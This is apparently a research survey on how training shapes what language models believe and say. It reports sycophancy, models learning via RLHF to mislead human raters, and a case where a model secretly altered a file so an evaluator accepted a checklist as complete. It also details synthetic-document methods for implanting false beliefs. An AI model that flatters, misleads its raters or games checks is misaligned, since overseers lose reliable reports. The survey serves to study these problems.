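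The "impossibility" in the title means that such training can't guarantee an honest system, not that an honest system is unlikely. Developers could avoid the result in several ways. They could use a training method that isn't indifferent, such as one that favours simpler systems, if they had reason to think that honesty is simpler than imitating an evaluator. They could also base feedback on the model's internal states instead of its answers alone, but that would require a reliable way to detect belief, which the probes described earlier don't yet provide.

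Adding harder examples also helps. If the developers plant a subtle bug, they know the right answer even when the engineer would miss it, so the model gets more reward for reporting the bug than for imitating her. In this respect, the problem is less severe than the one Cohen and colleagues describe, in which no observation could separate the two hypotheses. But the developers can plant only the kinds of bug they know about, and nobody can check the answers to the questions they most want to ask.

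Friedl and colleagues also explain why familiar methods for encouraging honest forecasts don't solve the problem. These methods rely on a goal the forecaster already has. A weather forecaster who wants a bonus, for example, will report her real probabilities if the bonus depends on a suitable measure of accuracy. Training, however, changes what a system aims at, and developers want the system to stay honest after training, when its answers are no longer rewarded.

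The theorems assume, for simplicity, that the developers and the system divide the world into the same variables, that every question has a clear meaning, and that an honest answer is the system's best guess, with no degrees of confidence. The first theorem also assumes that answers affect nothing in the world except the reward. Friedl and colleagues say that their analysis extends to systems that aren't agents, including the Scientist AI, although that proposal rules out training on the consequences of the system's answers.

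### Experiments on ratings and approval

The formal results show that feedback can reward the wrong answer, but not how often it does. Researchers have studied this most closely for sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell people what they want to hear.

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2023) examined about 15,000 pairs of answers for which people had recorded a preference. The study used a language model to label each answer for features such as truthfulness, writing quality and agreement with the user's views, then calculated how well each feature predicted people's choices. Agreement with the user's views was one of the best predictors. People also preferred truthful answers, other things being equal, so the data rewarded both truth and agreement, which conflict when the user is wrong.

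They also tested five AI assistants of the time. In one test, after an assistant answered a factual question correctly, the user said he didn't think that was right and asked if it was sure. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of the questions. When the researchers selected answers using a reward model trained on human preferences, some forms of sycophancy increased and others did not, so preference data can't be the whole explanation.

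In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) asked people to judge a model's answers from before and after RLHF, giving them three to ten minutes for each. The tasks were answering questions about a long passage and programming. People approved more of the answers after RLHF, but the model had not become better at the tasks. The rate at which they approved wrong answers rose by 24.1% for the questions and 18.3% for the programs. People with more time might have caught more of the errors, but limited time is normal for people who rate answers for a living.

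These results suggest that training on approval can make approval weaker evidence. Suppose half of a model's answers are correct, and evaluators approve 80% of the correct ones and 40% of the wrong ones. An approved answer is then correct with probability 0.67. If training raises the approval rate for wrong answers to 60% and changes nothing else, the probability falls to 0.57. Evaluators who rely on the old figure will trust the model too much, and any later training on their ratings will use weaker evidence.

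This can also happen with non-human evaluators. Lang and Forré describe a 2024 experiment by Denison and colleagues in which a language model altered a file without a simulated evaluator's knowledge, and the evaluator then accepted that a checklist was complete.

More recent work has extended the study of sycophancy from facts to personal advice. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than other people did. In two experiments with 1,604 participants, talking to a sycophantic model made people more convinced they were right in a conflict and less willing to repair it. Participants still rated the sycophantic model's answers as better and said they were more willing to use it again. Training a model on those ratings would therefore reinforce sycophancy.

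OpenAI had a problem of this kind with ChatGPT. On 25 April 2025, it released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, and within days withdrew it because the model had become excessively flattering. OpenAI later said that the update had included an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It thought this had weakened the influence of the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Before the release, automated tests and trials with a small number of users had looked good, but some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI's explanation is plausible and fits the experiments, but the company had changed several things at once, so we can't tell from this case how much of the effect came from the ratings.

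### A changed answer or a changed belief

When a user insists that the Alden bridge collapsed in 1913 and the informed model agrees, the model may have changed only its answer. If it still uses 1911 when someone else asks it to date a photograph of the ruins, it has kept its belief and told the user something else. If it now uses 1913 for every task, its belief has changed. Feedback training could teach a model to hide what it has stored when a user disagrees, or it could alter what the model has stored.

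Most of these experiments measure answers or people's reactions to them. Sharma and colleagues recorded what assistants said under pressure. An assistant that abandons a right answer after a single expression of doubt has received almost no new evidence about the question, so it seems more likely to have changed its answer than its belief. The test doesn't establish this, however, because the model may have treated the user's doubt as a reason to think it was wrong. Wen and colleagues measured whether people approved wrong answers, which people could do whether or not the model internally represented those answers as wrong. Cheng and colleagues studied advice, for which there is often no agreed fact that the model could believe or disbelieve.

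To separate the two, researchers need to ask about the same fact in a neutral setting, preferably in several tasks. The MASK benchmark does something similar by comparing what a model says under pressure with what it says when it has no reason to mislead anyone. Looking at internal states would be more direct. Wen and colleagues tried a probe that could detect when other researchers had deliberately trained a model to mislead, but it didn't work reliably on the models that RLHF had made misleading. These models may have represented their answers as wrong in a form that the probe couldn't find, or they may have learned to write persuasively without representing whether their answers were true.

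The first theorem of Friedl and colleagues concerns a system whose answers follow the evaluator's mistakes while its beliefs stay accurate. The beliefs stay accurate because the theorem covers ideal systems, which have to represent the world correctly to perform well in every situation. A real model might instead adopt the evaluator's mistake as its own belief, especially if the mistake earned a reward in many different tasks. If only the answer has changed, the correct information is still in the weights, and a better way of asking might recover it. A model whose belief has changed would be wrong even when it answered honestly, and it would need new evidence to correct the belief.

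## Experiments on training: do models take account of who is speaking?

To find out whether training has changed a model's beliefs or only its answers, researchers can train it on a falsehood and then check whether the falsehood shows up across many tasks. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, did this with 24 false statements. They used synthetic document fine-tuning, which trains a model on thousands of generated documents that all take the statement for granted. Researchers can also change who appears to be speaking in these documents, or add a notice that the documents are false, and see whether the model believes the statement any less.

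### Implanting a false belief

For each statement, Slocum and colleagues started with a several-paragraph description of a world in which it is true. In one such world, the standard temperature for baking cakes is 450°F instead of 350°F. A language model proposed types of document, such as textbooks and news articles, and then planned, wrote and revised documents that fitted the description. It produced 40,000 documents for each statement, each about 500 tokens long. The researchers then fine-tuned Meta's Llama 3.3 70B Instruct on a mixture of these documents and 40,000 ordinary web pages. They included the web pages so that Llama would not keep bringing up the statement in unrelated conversations.

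They then measured what they call belief depth, which has three parts. The first, generality, is whether the model uses the statement in other tasks. For example, they asked the cake model to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for bakery kitchens, and estimate what a bakery spends on maintaining its equipment. The second, robustness, is whether the belief survives scrutiny. They told the model that its recent training had included a falsehood, asked it to find the errors in a text that presupposed the statement, and had another model argue against the statement for four turns. The third, internal representation, is whether the model's internal states for the statement resemble its states for true statements, which they tested with probes.

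The researchers also tried two other ways of implanting the statements. Directly editing specific weights produced beliefs that rarely carried over to other tasks. When they put a statement in a persuasive prompt, the model used it in its work but often gave it up when challenged. Fine-tuning on documents worked better, although the results depended on how plausible the statement was.

| Class of statement | Example | Used in other tasks | When challenged | Stricter probe |
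|---|---|---|---|---|
| Events after the model's training text ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | Usually | Usually kept | Detected none |
| Earlier events | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | Usually | Usually kept | Detected two of five |
| Subtle technical falsehoods | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Usually | Usually kept | Detected them |
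| Egregious falsehoods | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Less often | Kept less reliably | Detected them |

Events after the training text ends are the weakest test of whether training can replace a belief, because the unaltered model often gave the false version too. When Slocum and colleagues had a reasoning model, Qwen3-32B, think longer about whether its information was reliable, it kept its implanted beliefs about as often as before. It changed its position partway through its reasoning at most 10% of the time.

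Models held some of the egregious beliefs inconsistently. A model trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. By Herrmann and Levinstein's standards, this belief does well on use in one kind of task but badly on coherence.

A positive result from an ordinary truth probe, trained on general knowledge, is weak evidence of a stable belief. Such a probe classified most of the implanted statements as true and the facts they replaced as false, but it did much the same for statements that were only in the prompt, which the model abandoned under pressure. For the stricter probe in the table, Slocum and colleagues implanted 20 false and 20 true statements in a smaller model and searched for any single pattern that separated the two groups. They note that even finding such a pattern doesn't prove that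 the model disbelieves the false statements, because the generated documents contained unusually many words expressing surprise, and the probe may have responded to those.

The stricter probe found nothing for the most plausible falsehoods. The models trained on them resemble the deceived Alden model, whose weights contain no sign that its documents were forged. A false belief can be as deep as a true one on all three measures, so depth is good evidence that a model believes something, but not that it knows it.

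### Credible names and notices of falsity

Slocum and colleagues next revised the documents to make their sources more or less credible. One version replaced the fictional people and institutions with well-known real ones, another used believable fictional ones, and a third removed all affiliations. None of these changes noticeably affected what the model believed. Replacing technical language with everyday language did weaken belief on some measures, but it also made the documents more generic, so the loss of authority may not have been the cause.

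The researchers then began every document with a notice that the document was synthetic and was meant to make language models believe something false. A longer version also identified which parts were false. When asked whether such documents were trustworthy, the model easily recognised the notice and called them false. Yet after training on them, it believed the more plausible falsehoods about as strongly as it did without the notices. The notices weakened only its belief in the egregious falsehoods. More conspicuous notices, such as one stating that the document came from "Makebelievistan", did not help.

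The model learned the claim in these documents and used it when no notice was present. It could have predicted the documents just as well by learning only that texts with such a notice make that claim.

One kind of warning did work. The researchers trained the model on generated conversations that each began by telling it that certain statements were false and that it must pretend they were true. After they removed this instruction, the model did not believe even the plausible statements. They suggest that the training had changed how the model plays a role but not its ordinary answers. The same instruction was less effective at the top of documents. It prevented belief in the egregious statements and weakened belief in others on one of the measures.

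*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) used a similar training setup for the opposite purpose. It placed a fact in a marked block before each document that presupposed it, so that a model would believe the fact whenever a prompt contained it. This worked better than prompting the original model, but the model abandoned the resulting beliefs more easily when challenged than it did beliefs from the standard method. Training can apparently tie a claim at least partly to the context in which it appeared, if that context gives the model a reason to expect the claim.

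LawZero plans to record most text as reports, but given these findings, a label in front of a document may not be enough to stop a model from storing the content as fact. The findings don't refute the plan, because LawZero wants to train a different kind of system with a different objective. They do make it risky to assume that an ordinary language model would benefit from the labels.

### What made the documents convincing

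Since the speaker's credibility mattered so little, Slocum and colleagues looked for what else about the documents had persuaded the model. They started with poor documents that contradicted one another, mentioned the false statement only vaguely, and had obvious signs of being generated, such as unfilled spaces for names. They then corrected one fault at a time. Making the documents consistent with the description greatly strengthened the model's belief, as did stating the falsehood clearly and directly. Making them more realistic mattered much less.

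A model trained on paraphrases of a single description did as well on direct questions about the falsehood as one trained on many kinds of document, but it was worse at applying the falsehood to indirectly related matters, such as the wear on a bakery's ovens.

*Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* offers a possible explanation for why consistency matters. Training a model to predict text is mathematically equivalent to looking for a short encoding of it. Errors that the model can't predict from the question have to be encoded one by one, which makes the encoding longer. A coherent set of errors follows a rule, and that rule may take no more space to describe than the truth. On this account, when 40,000 documents agree about the temperature of ovens, nothing in training pushes the model to filter anything out.

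A statement's plausibility to the model before fine-tuning also mattered. Slocum and colleagues gave the model multiple-choice questions beforehand and recorded the probability it assigned to the false options. Across the 24 statements, this probability accounted for about 60% of the variation in success on most measures. The model's ratings of each statement's plausibility from 1 to 10 predicted success less well.

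The model could also judge the documents' origin to some extent. Before training, it rated the documents on most topics as highly synthetic, but it still came to believe them. After training, it rated them as more realistic, and for some plausible falsehoods it rated the generated documents as more realistic than genuine web pages. This undermines the possible safeguard of having a model check a belief by reconsidering its source, since the model may find the source convincing because it already holds the belief.

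### Sources that were right before

Other researchers have found that models do learn which sources to trust. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, replaced the names of famous people with meaningless aliases. Each definition consisted of a tag, an alias and a name, such as "qwerty xyz Cleopatra". The tag stood for a source. It was a random string, so the model could not have learned in pretraining how reliable that source was.

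Training had two stages. The first included definitions together with questions and answers about the aliases. The answers always fitted the definitions that had one tag and never fitted those that had the other. For example, if a definition with the reliable tag identified xyz as Cleopatra, the answer to "What did xyz do?" was "Queen". The second stage contained only definitions of new aliases, some with the reliable tag and some with the unreliable one. The researchers then asked the model about the new aliases.

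The model answered more questions correctly about aliases with the reliable tag than about the other set, so the tags affected its learning. The difference was small but consistent across 20 runs with different random strings. The second stage gave the model no reward for treating the tags differently, so the first stage must have changed how it learned from new text. Krasheninnikov and colleagues call this implicit meta-learning, because the model learned something about how to learn although nobody had designed the training to teach it that.

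The researchers also varied how reliable the tags were. When each tag was right half the time, the tags made no difference to what the model learned. As the gap in reliability between the two tags grew, the model favoured the more reliable one more strongly. When the tags were 95% accurate at indicating whether a definition was correct, the model relied on them too much, giving them more weight than direct evidence about individual definitions. It learned wrong definitions with the more reliable tag better than correct definitions with the less reliable tag, even though other training examples contradicted the wrong ones and confirmed the correct ones.

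*Taken out of context* (2023) describes a similar experiment with conflicting claims. The researchers trained GPT-3 on descriptions of 60 fictional chatbots from two sources, "TechNews" and "BusinessNews", which disagreed about what each chatbot did. For 40 of the chatbots, the training data also included descriptions without a source, which matched one of the two. The researchers varied how often these descriptions matched TechNews, and then asked GPT-3 about the remaining 20 chatbots.

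| How often TechNews was right in training | How often the model gave TechNews's answer |
|---|---|
| 100% | 98% |
| 90% | 100% |
| 75% | 92% |
| 50% | 60% |

The effect is large, and it almost disappears when the two sources have equally good records. The model chose TechNews 92% of the time, although TechNews was right 75% of the time. This doesn't necessarily make the model overconfident, because if it has to pick one answer, it should always pick the likelier one. The experiment measured the model's answers, not its confidence. The model also only had to recall descriptions. When the researchers asked it to act on them, the early results were inconclusive.

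*Correct Labels Are Not Enough* (2026) found the same pattern with annotations on multiple-choice questions. The more reliably an annotation had marked the correct option in training, the more often models followed it when it was misleading. The annotation was part of the question, so the experiment tested whether models follow a cue rather than whether they store a claim as true.

### When a source's name makes a difference

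These findings can be reconciled with those of Slocum and colleagues if a source marker affects learning only when it has helped the model predict other text. A tag that was right half the time gave no such help, and models ignored it. In the synthetic documents, the name of a famous university gave little help, because every document asserted the same falsehood whichever source it cited. A notice that the claim was false would not have improved predictions either, because the text below it always asserted the claim.

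This explanation fits the main results but has some difficulties. Llama had already processed an enormous amount of text before the experiment, and claims from well-known institutions were presumably consistent with the rest of that text more often than claims from unknown people. The institutions' names should therefore have had a good record. *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) found that models do favour institutional sources when documents in the prompt conflict, although repeating the less credible claim could reverse this preference. Perhaps a name in the middle of a text is a poor guide to reliability, because jokes and advertisements mention universities too. Or the name's effect may have been too small to notice after 40,000 documents that all agreed.

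Krasheninnikov and colleagues also included a tag that the model had never seen before the second stage. When asked to name the person behind each alias, the model did better with this new tag than with the reliable one. They couldn't explain this, and the model did better with the reliable tag when they combined the two stages. Still, the result with separate stages counts against the idea that a source needs a good record before a model will learn from it. It seems more likely that models absorb whatever they are trained on by default, and absorb less from a source with a bad record. That would also explain why real names, invented names and no names worked equally well for Slocum and colleagues, since none of these had a bad record.

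Researchers could test this by combining the experiments. They would first train a model on a source that other text regularly contradicts, then attach that source's name to training documents containing a plausible falsehood, and measure how deeply the model believes it. If models discount sources with bad records, the name should weaken the belief, even though a plain notice that the documents are false does not.

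In these experiments, a source has a good record if it agrees with other training text, whether or not it is true. In the first stage, the researchers supplied the correct answers, and the tags matched them. But in a corpus full of conspiracy theories, a website that repeats them would be a good predictor of other pages, and the same process would teach a model to learn more from it. Krasheninnikov and colleagues say a model could be misled this way, either by accident or on purpose.

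### Learning from a source without remembering it

In implicit meta-learning, a model can also use a source's reliability without being able to say what the source was. Krasheninnikov and colleagues used a probe to look for traces of the tag in the model's internal states while it answered questions about an alias. With definitions in the order tag, alias, name, the probe couldn't identify which tag had introduced the alias, or even whether the training data had defined the alias, although the tag had affected how well the model learned. When they put the alias before the tag, the probe succeeded.

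Because the probe failed, the model probably doesn't recall when answering that a definition came from a bad source and then ignore the definition, though the failure doesn't prove that the information is missing. The researchers found some support for a different explanation, based on how training changes the weights. After the first stage, learning a definition with the reliable tag changed the weights in a direction more similar to that of learning the matching answers, so the definition itself taught the model more about the answers. The researchers don't know exactly why the directions became aligned.

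If this is right, source labels in the training data can give a model's beliefs a better origin, but the model may still be unable to identify where any particular belief came from.

Developers who want a model to cite its sources may have to train it specifically to do so. *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models* (2024) describes a method that gives each pretraining document an identifier, then fine-tunes the model to respond to questions with both an answer and the supporting document's identifier. The test uses documents whose identifiers never appeared in the fine-tuning examples. Users could check a claim against the document cited by a model that passed, but unreliable documents may still have influenced the model as much as reliable ones during training.

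### Web addresses in pretraining

All these experiments either fine-tuned an existing model or used very small artificial datasets. Other researchers have added source information to pretraining, usually by putting each page's web address before its text. They mainly wanted to make training more efficient. *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025) reports that a model trained this way on 60 billion tokens matched the average score across nine standard tests of an ordinary model trained on 100 billion.

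The same work found that giving each document a score for its educational quality produced no noticeable improvement, and neither did labels for its topic and format. If web addresses helped mainly because the model had learned which websites to trust, we would expect a quality score to help too. Gao and colleagues found that a short generated description of each document's topic, such as "Technology leader biography", worked almost as well as its web address. They think metadata helps by grouping similar documents, though they also suggest that the model may learn to prioritize useful sources.

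*Beyond URLs* (2025) tests parts of the address separately. The domain, such as en.wikipedia.org, identifies the website, while the rest of the address usually indicates the topic. The domain alone improved results, but less than the full address did. So information about the website seems to help somewhat, and information about the topic seems to add to that benefit.

Labels may also help less when a question is short. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* used artificial languages and found that training with metadata improved performance when the text before the prediction was long enough for the model to infer the information in the metadata. A one-line question about a bridge may not contain enough clues for that.

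The clearest evidence that a label can affect which facts a model stores comes from Allen-Zhu and Li's *Physics of Language Models* (2024). They trained small models on invented biographies mixed with useless text, and estimated how many bits of biographical information each model stored. When there were seven useless tokens for every useful one, and each useful fact appeared 100 times, the models stored about a twentieth as much as they did without the useless text. Putting the same special token before every useful passage, without explaining what it meant, raised this to about half.

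The effect is large, but the useless text was not false and didn't contradict the biographies. As Krasheninnikov and colleagues point out, useful text here means text about people who appear frequently. The experiment shows that a label can help a model allocate its limited storage. A model might use a label in this way and still treat a well-publicised hoax as true, since a hoax that thousands of pages discuss is very useful for predicting those pages.

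None of these pretraining experiments tested whether a model is less likely to believe a false claim when the claim appears with the address of an unreliable website. To test that, researchers would need to plant the same claims under different addresses during pretraining and then measure belief as Slocum and colleagues did.

### Generated documents and natural text

The documents used in synthetic document fine-tuning all support the same statement, whereas real pages about a contested claim include corrections, doubts and arguments. The synthetic documents also come together near the end of training, when no later text can correct them. The 40,000 web pages in the mixture were about other things. These experiments therefore show what happens when a model is trained on a coherent falsehood that almost nothing in its recent training contradicts. They can't show how often this happens in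 pretraining, or whether a source's credibility would matter more if credible and less credible sources disagreed.

Experiments with conflicting documents come closer to this situation. *Layer of Truth* (2025) continues a model's pretraining on a mixture of true and false versions of the same facts, with the false share varying from 10% to 100%. *Where Knowledge Collides* (2026) does something similar with pairs of biographies that differ in one detail, such as the person's university. But *Layer of Truth* uses only text about the disputed facts, which is still far from a natural mixture. It also defines belief as a preference between two completions of a sentence, which is a much weaker test than belief depth.

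*Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* explains why comparing pairs of answers can make a model look better at finding the truth than it is. Suppose half the documents state the correct answer and the other half are divided equally among five errors. A model that only reproduces these frequencies gives the correct answer a probability of 0.5 and each error 0.1. The correct answer is then more probable than the error in every pair, although the model has filtered out nothing. A fair test compares the probability of the correct answer with the combined probability of all the errors.

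### Whether a Bayesian would have believed the documents

A model that believes 40,000 agreeing documents is not necessarily irrational. Suppose a Bayesian gives an implanted statement a prior probability of one in a million and treats each document as independent and very weak evidence, with a likelihood ratio of 1.01. After about 1,400 documents, the statement would be as likely true as false. After 40,000, the odds in its favour would be more than 10^160 to 1.

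Most of the differences in credibility that Slocum and colleagues introduced would also have little effect on this Bayesian's final belief. Raising the likelihood ratio from 1.01 to 2 would make the Bayesian certain sooner, but the result after 40,000 documents would look the same. So their finding about credible names is what we should expect from a believer who treats the documents as independent, at least for statements that the model ended up believing firmly. A test with fewer documents, or with sources on both sides, would be more sensitive to credibility.

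A Bayesian who took the documents for independent would have believed the inverse cube law of gravity as firmly as the story about the golfer, because so much evidence overwhelms almost any prior. The model, however, believed egregiously false claims less firmly, which would make sense if it had treated the documents as copies of a single report. A report with a likelihood ratio of 100 would raise a probability of 0.1 to 0.92, but would raise a probability of one in a million to only about one in ten thousand.

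One pipeline produced all the documents from the same description, so treating them as copies would also have been more accurate. A model that did this should have gained nothing from going from 2,000 documents to 40,000, but the increase clearly strengthened the egregious beliefs. For the more plausible statements, Slocum and colleagues could train on far fewer documents, repeated many times, and the model believed the statement about as strongly. A Bayesian would learn nothing from reading the same page twice. The model's behaviour is easier to explain by how training works. Each pass adjusts the weights again, and an adjustment that conflicts with much of what the model has already stored takes more repetitions.

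The notices of falsity rule out a Bayesian defence more clearly. Suppose a document with such a notice is ten times as likely to appear if its main claim is false as if it is true. The likelihood ratio is then 0.1, so one document lowers the probability of the claim from 0.1 to about 0.01. Each further independent document lowers it again, while copies leave it at about 0.01. Either way, someone who took account of the notices would have ended up more doubtful of the claim than before reading any of the documents.

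## Experiments on prompting: do models weigh evidence rationally?

Slocum and colleagues found that notices marking plausible training documents as false did little to stop Llama from believing them, although Llama easily recognised the same notices when asked about a document in its prompt. A model may therefore use evidence better when the evidence is in its prompt than when the model has been trained on it.

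Two tests, coherence and responsiveness, help to judge whether a model uses such evidence rationally. A model is coherent if its probabilities fit together, which Herrmann and Levinstein also require of beliefs. It is responsive if new evidence moves its probabilities in the right direction, and by an amount that suits the reliability of the source. A model can pass either test and fail the other. For example, a model would be coherent but completely unresponsive if it gave a probability of 0.7 that the Alden bridge collapsed in 1911 and 0.3 that it didn't, whatever documents a user pasted in.

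### An argument that coherence is impossible

The philosopher Simon Goldstein, in *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational*, argues that no next-word predictor can be fully coherent. When asked "How likely is A?", a model assigns probabilities to possible answers, such as "10%" and "30%", and then outputs one of them.

| View | Probability of the view | A | B | A or B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| View 1 | 0.4 | 30% | 40% | 70% |
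| View 2 | 0.3 | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| View 3 | 0.3 | 20% | 10% | 30% |
| Weighted average | | 21% | 25% | 46% |

Each view is coherent. But if someone asks about A, B and "A or B" in separate conversations, a model that always gives its most probable answer will say 30%, 40% and 30%. Its answers on A and B come from view 1, but on "A or B" the other two views give the same answer, and their combined probability is higher. A person with the same doubts would give the weighted averages, which are coherent.

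Incoherence can cost the model money. Suppose it trades bets that pay $100, at prices that match its answers. It buys a bet on A for $30 and a bet on B for $40, and sells a bet on "A or B" for $30, which leaves it $40 down. If either event happens, it collects $100 and pays out $100. If neither happens, no bet pays out. The model loses $40 in every case. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book.

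Goldstein extends the argument to choices. A model that divides its probability among several rankings of three options can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, so someone could charge it a small fee for each swap. The problem is worse in chatbots because they usually pick their answers partly at random instead of always giving the most probable one, and so may answer the same question differently each time.

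One reply is to derive a model's degrees of belief from its next-token probabilities instead of the percentages it states. Hofweber and colleagues (2024) do this roughly by comparing how probable "yes" and "no" are as answers to "Is it the case that A?" They argue that norms of coherence do apply to language models. Goldstein responds that these probabilities don't work as beliefs do, because a person's beliefs lead to action by combining with her desires, whereas a model's token probabilities produce its output directly. This response is less persuasive under the weak definition of belief, which doesn't mention desires.

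Goldstein grants that a model could be coherent within one conversation. If the prompt contains its earlier answers of 30% for A and 40% for B, a capable model can work out that "A or B" must be 70%. We might then attribute beliefs to the conversation rather than the underlying model. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) therefore tests coherence both across separate chats and within a single chat, and treats within-chat coherence as the weaker requirement.

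The argument also depends on the model spreading its probability over several answers. A model that gave nearly all its probability to "21%", "25%" and "46%" would be coherent even in separate conversations. Goldstein argues that prediction training discourages such concentration, because a model predicts text better if it stays uncertain about which figure a writer will give. He treats later training as irrelevant to his argument, but such training can change the distribution of answers. A suitable reward for accurate probabilities favours the weighted average, and a model that reasons in writing before it answers can calculate that average. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) describes several studies in which further training reduced incoherence, including one that based rewards on how the forecast events turned out.

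### How incoherent current models are

The argument doesn't settle how trained systems behave, so researchers have to measure it. In *Latent Coherence*, Potash (2026) asked seven models questions in separate conversations, the situation Goldstein describes. In one type of question, the prompt listed several sources' reports about a claim and how often each source had been right before. The model gave the claim's probability. In other conversations, it gave the probability that a particular source was careful, and the probability of the claim if that source was careful and if it was careless.

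These answers should obey the law of total probability. Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.7 to the source being careful, and 0.9 to the claim if the source is careful and 0.4 if it is careless. The claim should then have probability 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.75. If the model answers 0.6 when asked directly for this probability, its answers are incoherent. Potash measured such gaps in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds. Near a probability of one half, a gap of 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points.

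| Model | Average gap | Gap that persists across wordings | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.34 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.38 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.27 | 0.37 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.47 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.73 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.41 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.50 |

The persistent gap is the part of the gap that remains after removing variation due to wording, which is estimated by asking some questions in three wordings. This measure gives extra weight to large gaps, so it can exceed the average gap. GLM and Gemini have the same average gap, but GLM's mostly changes with the wording, so averaging several answers would reduce it. Gemini's judgments are inconsistent whatever the wording.

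For GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, the average gaps are only 1.5 and 1.9 percentage points. A gap of 1.5 points is worth $1.50 on a bet that pays $100. Goldstein's argument may be correct about an ideal standard, but it doesn't imply that these two models are seriously incoherent on short, well-defined problems. Weaker models did much worse when the prompt used words like "usually" instead of numbers and the claim combined several linked statements. Gemini's average gap then rose to 0.64 and Haiku's to 0.80. Open-ended forecasts might be harder still, because they have no agreed method of calculation.

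Coherent answers can also be wrong. GPT-6.1 Sol's average error was about four times its average gap, although some error was unavoidable where the correct figure depended on numbers that the prompt gave only in words. Each model tended to make larger errors where its gaps were larger. This correlation is partly inevitable, since two conflicting answers can't both be right, but it is useful because anyone can measure the gap without knowing the correct answer.

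The result also depends on how researchers measure the probability. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) tested whether the probabilities of a statement and its negation add up to 1. For the open-weight model Qwen3.8-27B, the sum was off by 0.293 when the researchers used the probability of the model's first token, and by 0.122 when it stated a probability in words. Perfect coherence is too strict a standard on either measure. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* used probes to estimate how strongly models represent statements as true, false or neither. No model met all of the paper's coherence conditions for more than 0.206% of the pairs of statements in any subject.

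### Whether confidence follows the evidence

In *From Evidence to Belief*, Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025) tested responsiveness in two older models, GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o. They asked the models questions about science, trivia and arithmetic, with and without a supporting passage, and then altered the passage. They measured confidence by asking the model for a number, by using the probabilities of its output tokens, and by sampling several answers to see how much they agreed.

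For GPT-3.5-turbo on the science questions, the stated confidence and accuracy were as follows.

| Passage in the prompt | Stated confidence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.1% | 67.0% |
| Original supporting passage | 94.3% | 84.1% |
| About half of its sentences | 92.8% | 77.0% |
| Original plus sentences that contradict it | 94.5% | 84.7% |
| Only sentences that conflict with the original | 82.7% | 57.2% |
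| Passage about a different question | 71.4% | 53.0% |
| Right answer reached by a guess or bad reasoning | 83.5% | 85.4% |

Good evidence raised confidence on every measure, as a Bayesian would expect. An irrelevant passage reduced both confidence and accuracy, when it should have made no difference. It did less harm when it came from an entirely different field, such as an arithmetic problem beside a science question. Perhaps the models could more easily disregard a passage that was obviously out of place.

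Conflicting evidence significantly reduced confidence only when GPT-4o stated its confidence as a number. Kim and colleagues count the lack of a significant drop in the other cases as a failure to respond to evidence against a belief. But they measured confidence in whatever answer the model gave, and a model that changes its answer after reading new evidence may reasonably be confident in the new one. On arithmetic problems, conflicting passages raised GPT-3.5-turbo's stated confidence from 74% to 93%, while its accuracy fell from 8% to 2%. To test responsiveness properly, researchers would need to track the probability the model gives to one fixed answer.

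In a further test, every passage contained the right answer, but the passages varied in reliability. They cited an authority or an anonymous post, gave more or less detail, were recent or old, or described an experiment or a casual observation. Stated confidence and agreement among samples were both higher for the more reliable version, but token probabilities often didn't reflect the difference. Nobody had calculated how much higher stated confidence should have been, so the experiment can't show whether the increase was the right size.

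### Comparing a model with an exact Bayesian answer

*Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* (Hase, Hofweber and colleagues, 2024) makes this kind of comparison for model editing, in which developers adjust a model's weights to replace one stored fact. It also explains why it is usually hard to decide what a rational model would believe after the edit.

An edit typically consists of a phrase such as "The Space Needle is in" and the new ending "London". It doesn't include a source or supporting evidence, so a rational believer couldn't tell how much weight to give it. Even when you trust a claim, its consequences can be unclear. If you learn that Obama and Trudeau are compatriots, you still have to decide whether both are American, Canadian, or from somewhere else. The answer depends on your other beliefs, and researchers rarely know which of these a model has. A rational believer also has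 other things to do, so it shouldn't put unlimited effort into working out the consequences of one new fact.

To avoid these difficulties, Hase and colleagues built an artificial world in which they knew how facts were related. For example, where a person studied affected her probable occupation. They trained a small model, with 83 million parameters, on sentences about this world. They also fitted a Bayesian model to the same sentences, and it treated each edit as a specified amount of new evidence. It calculated the probability of an occupation as

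P(occupation) = sum over schools of P(occupation | school) × P(school).

Suppose an edit makes it 95% probable that Grace attended a certain university, where 60% of graduates become politicians, compared with 5% elsewhere. The probability that she is a politician should then be 0.95 × 0.6 + 0.05 × 0.05, or about 0.57.

The edited language model learned the new fact but not what followed from it. When the edit should have changed the answer to a related question, the model gave the edited fact correctly every time but the related answer only 1% of the time. Its probability for the related fact differed from the Bayesian probability by 0.59 on average, up from 0.34 before the edit. Hase and colleagues point out that adjusting the weights to make one sentence more probable looks much like ordinary prediction training, and they see no reason it should produce rational revision.

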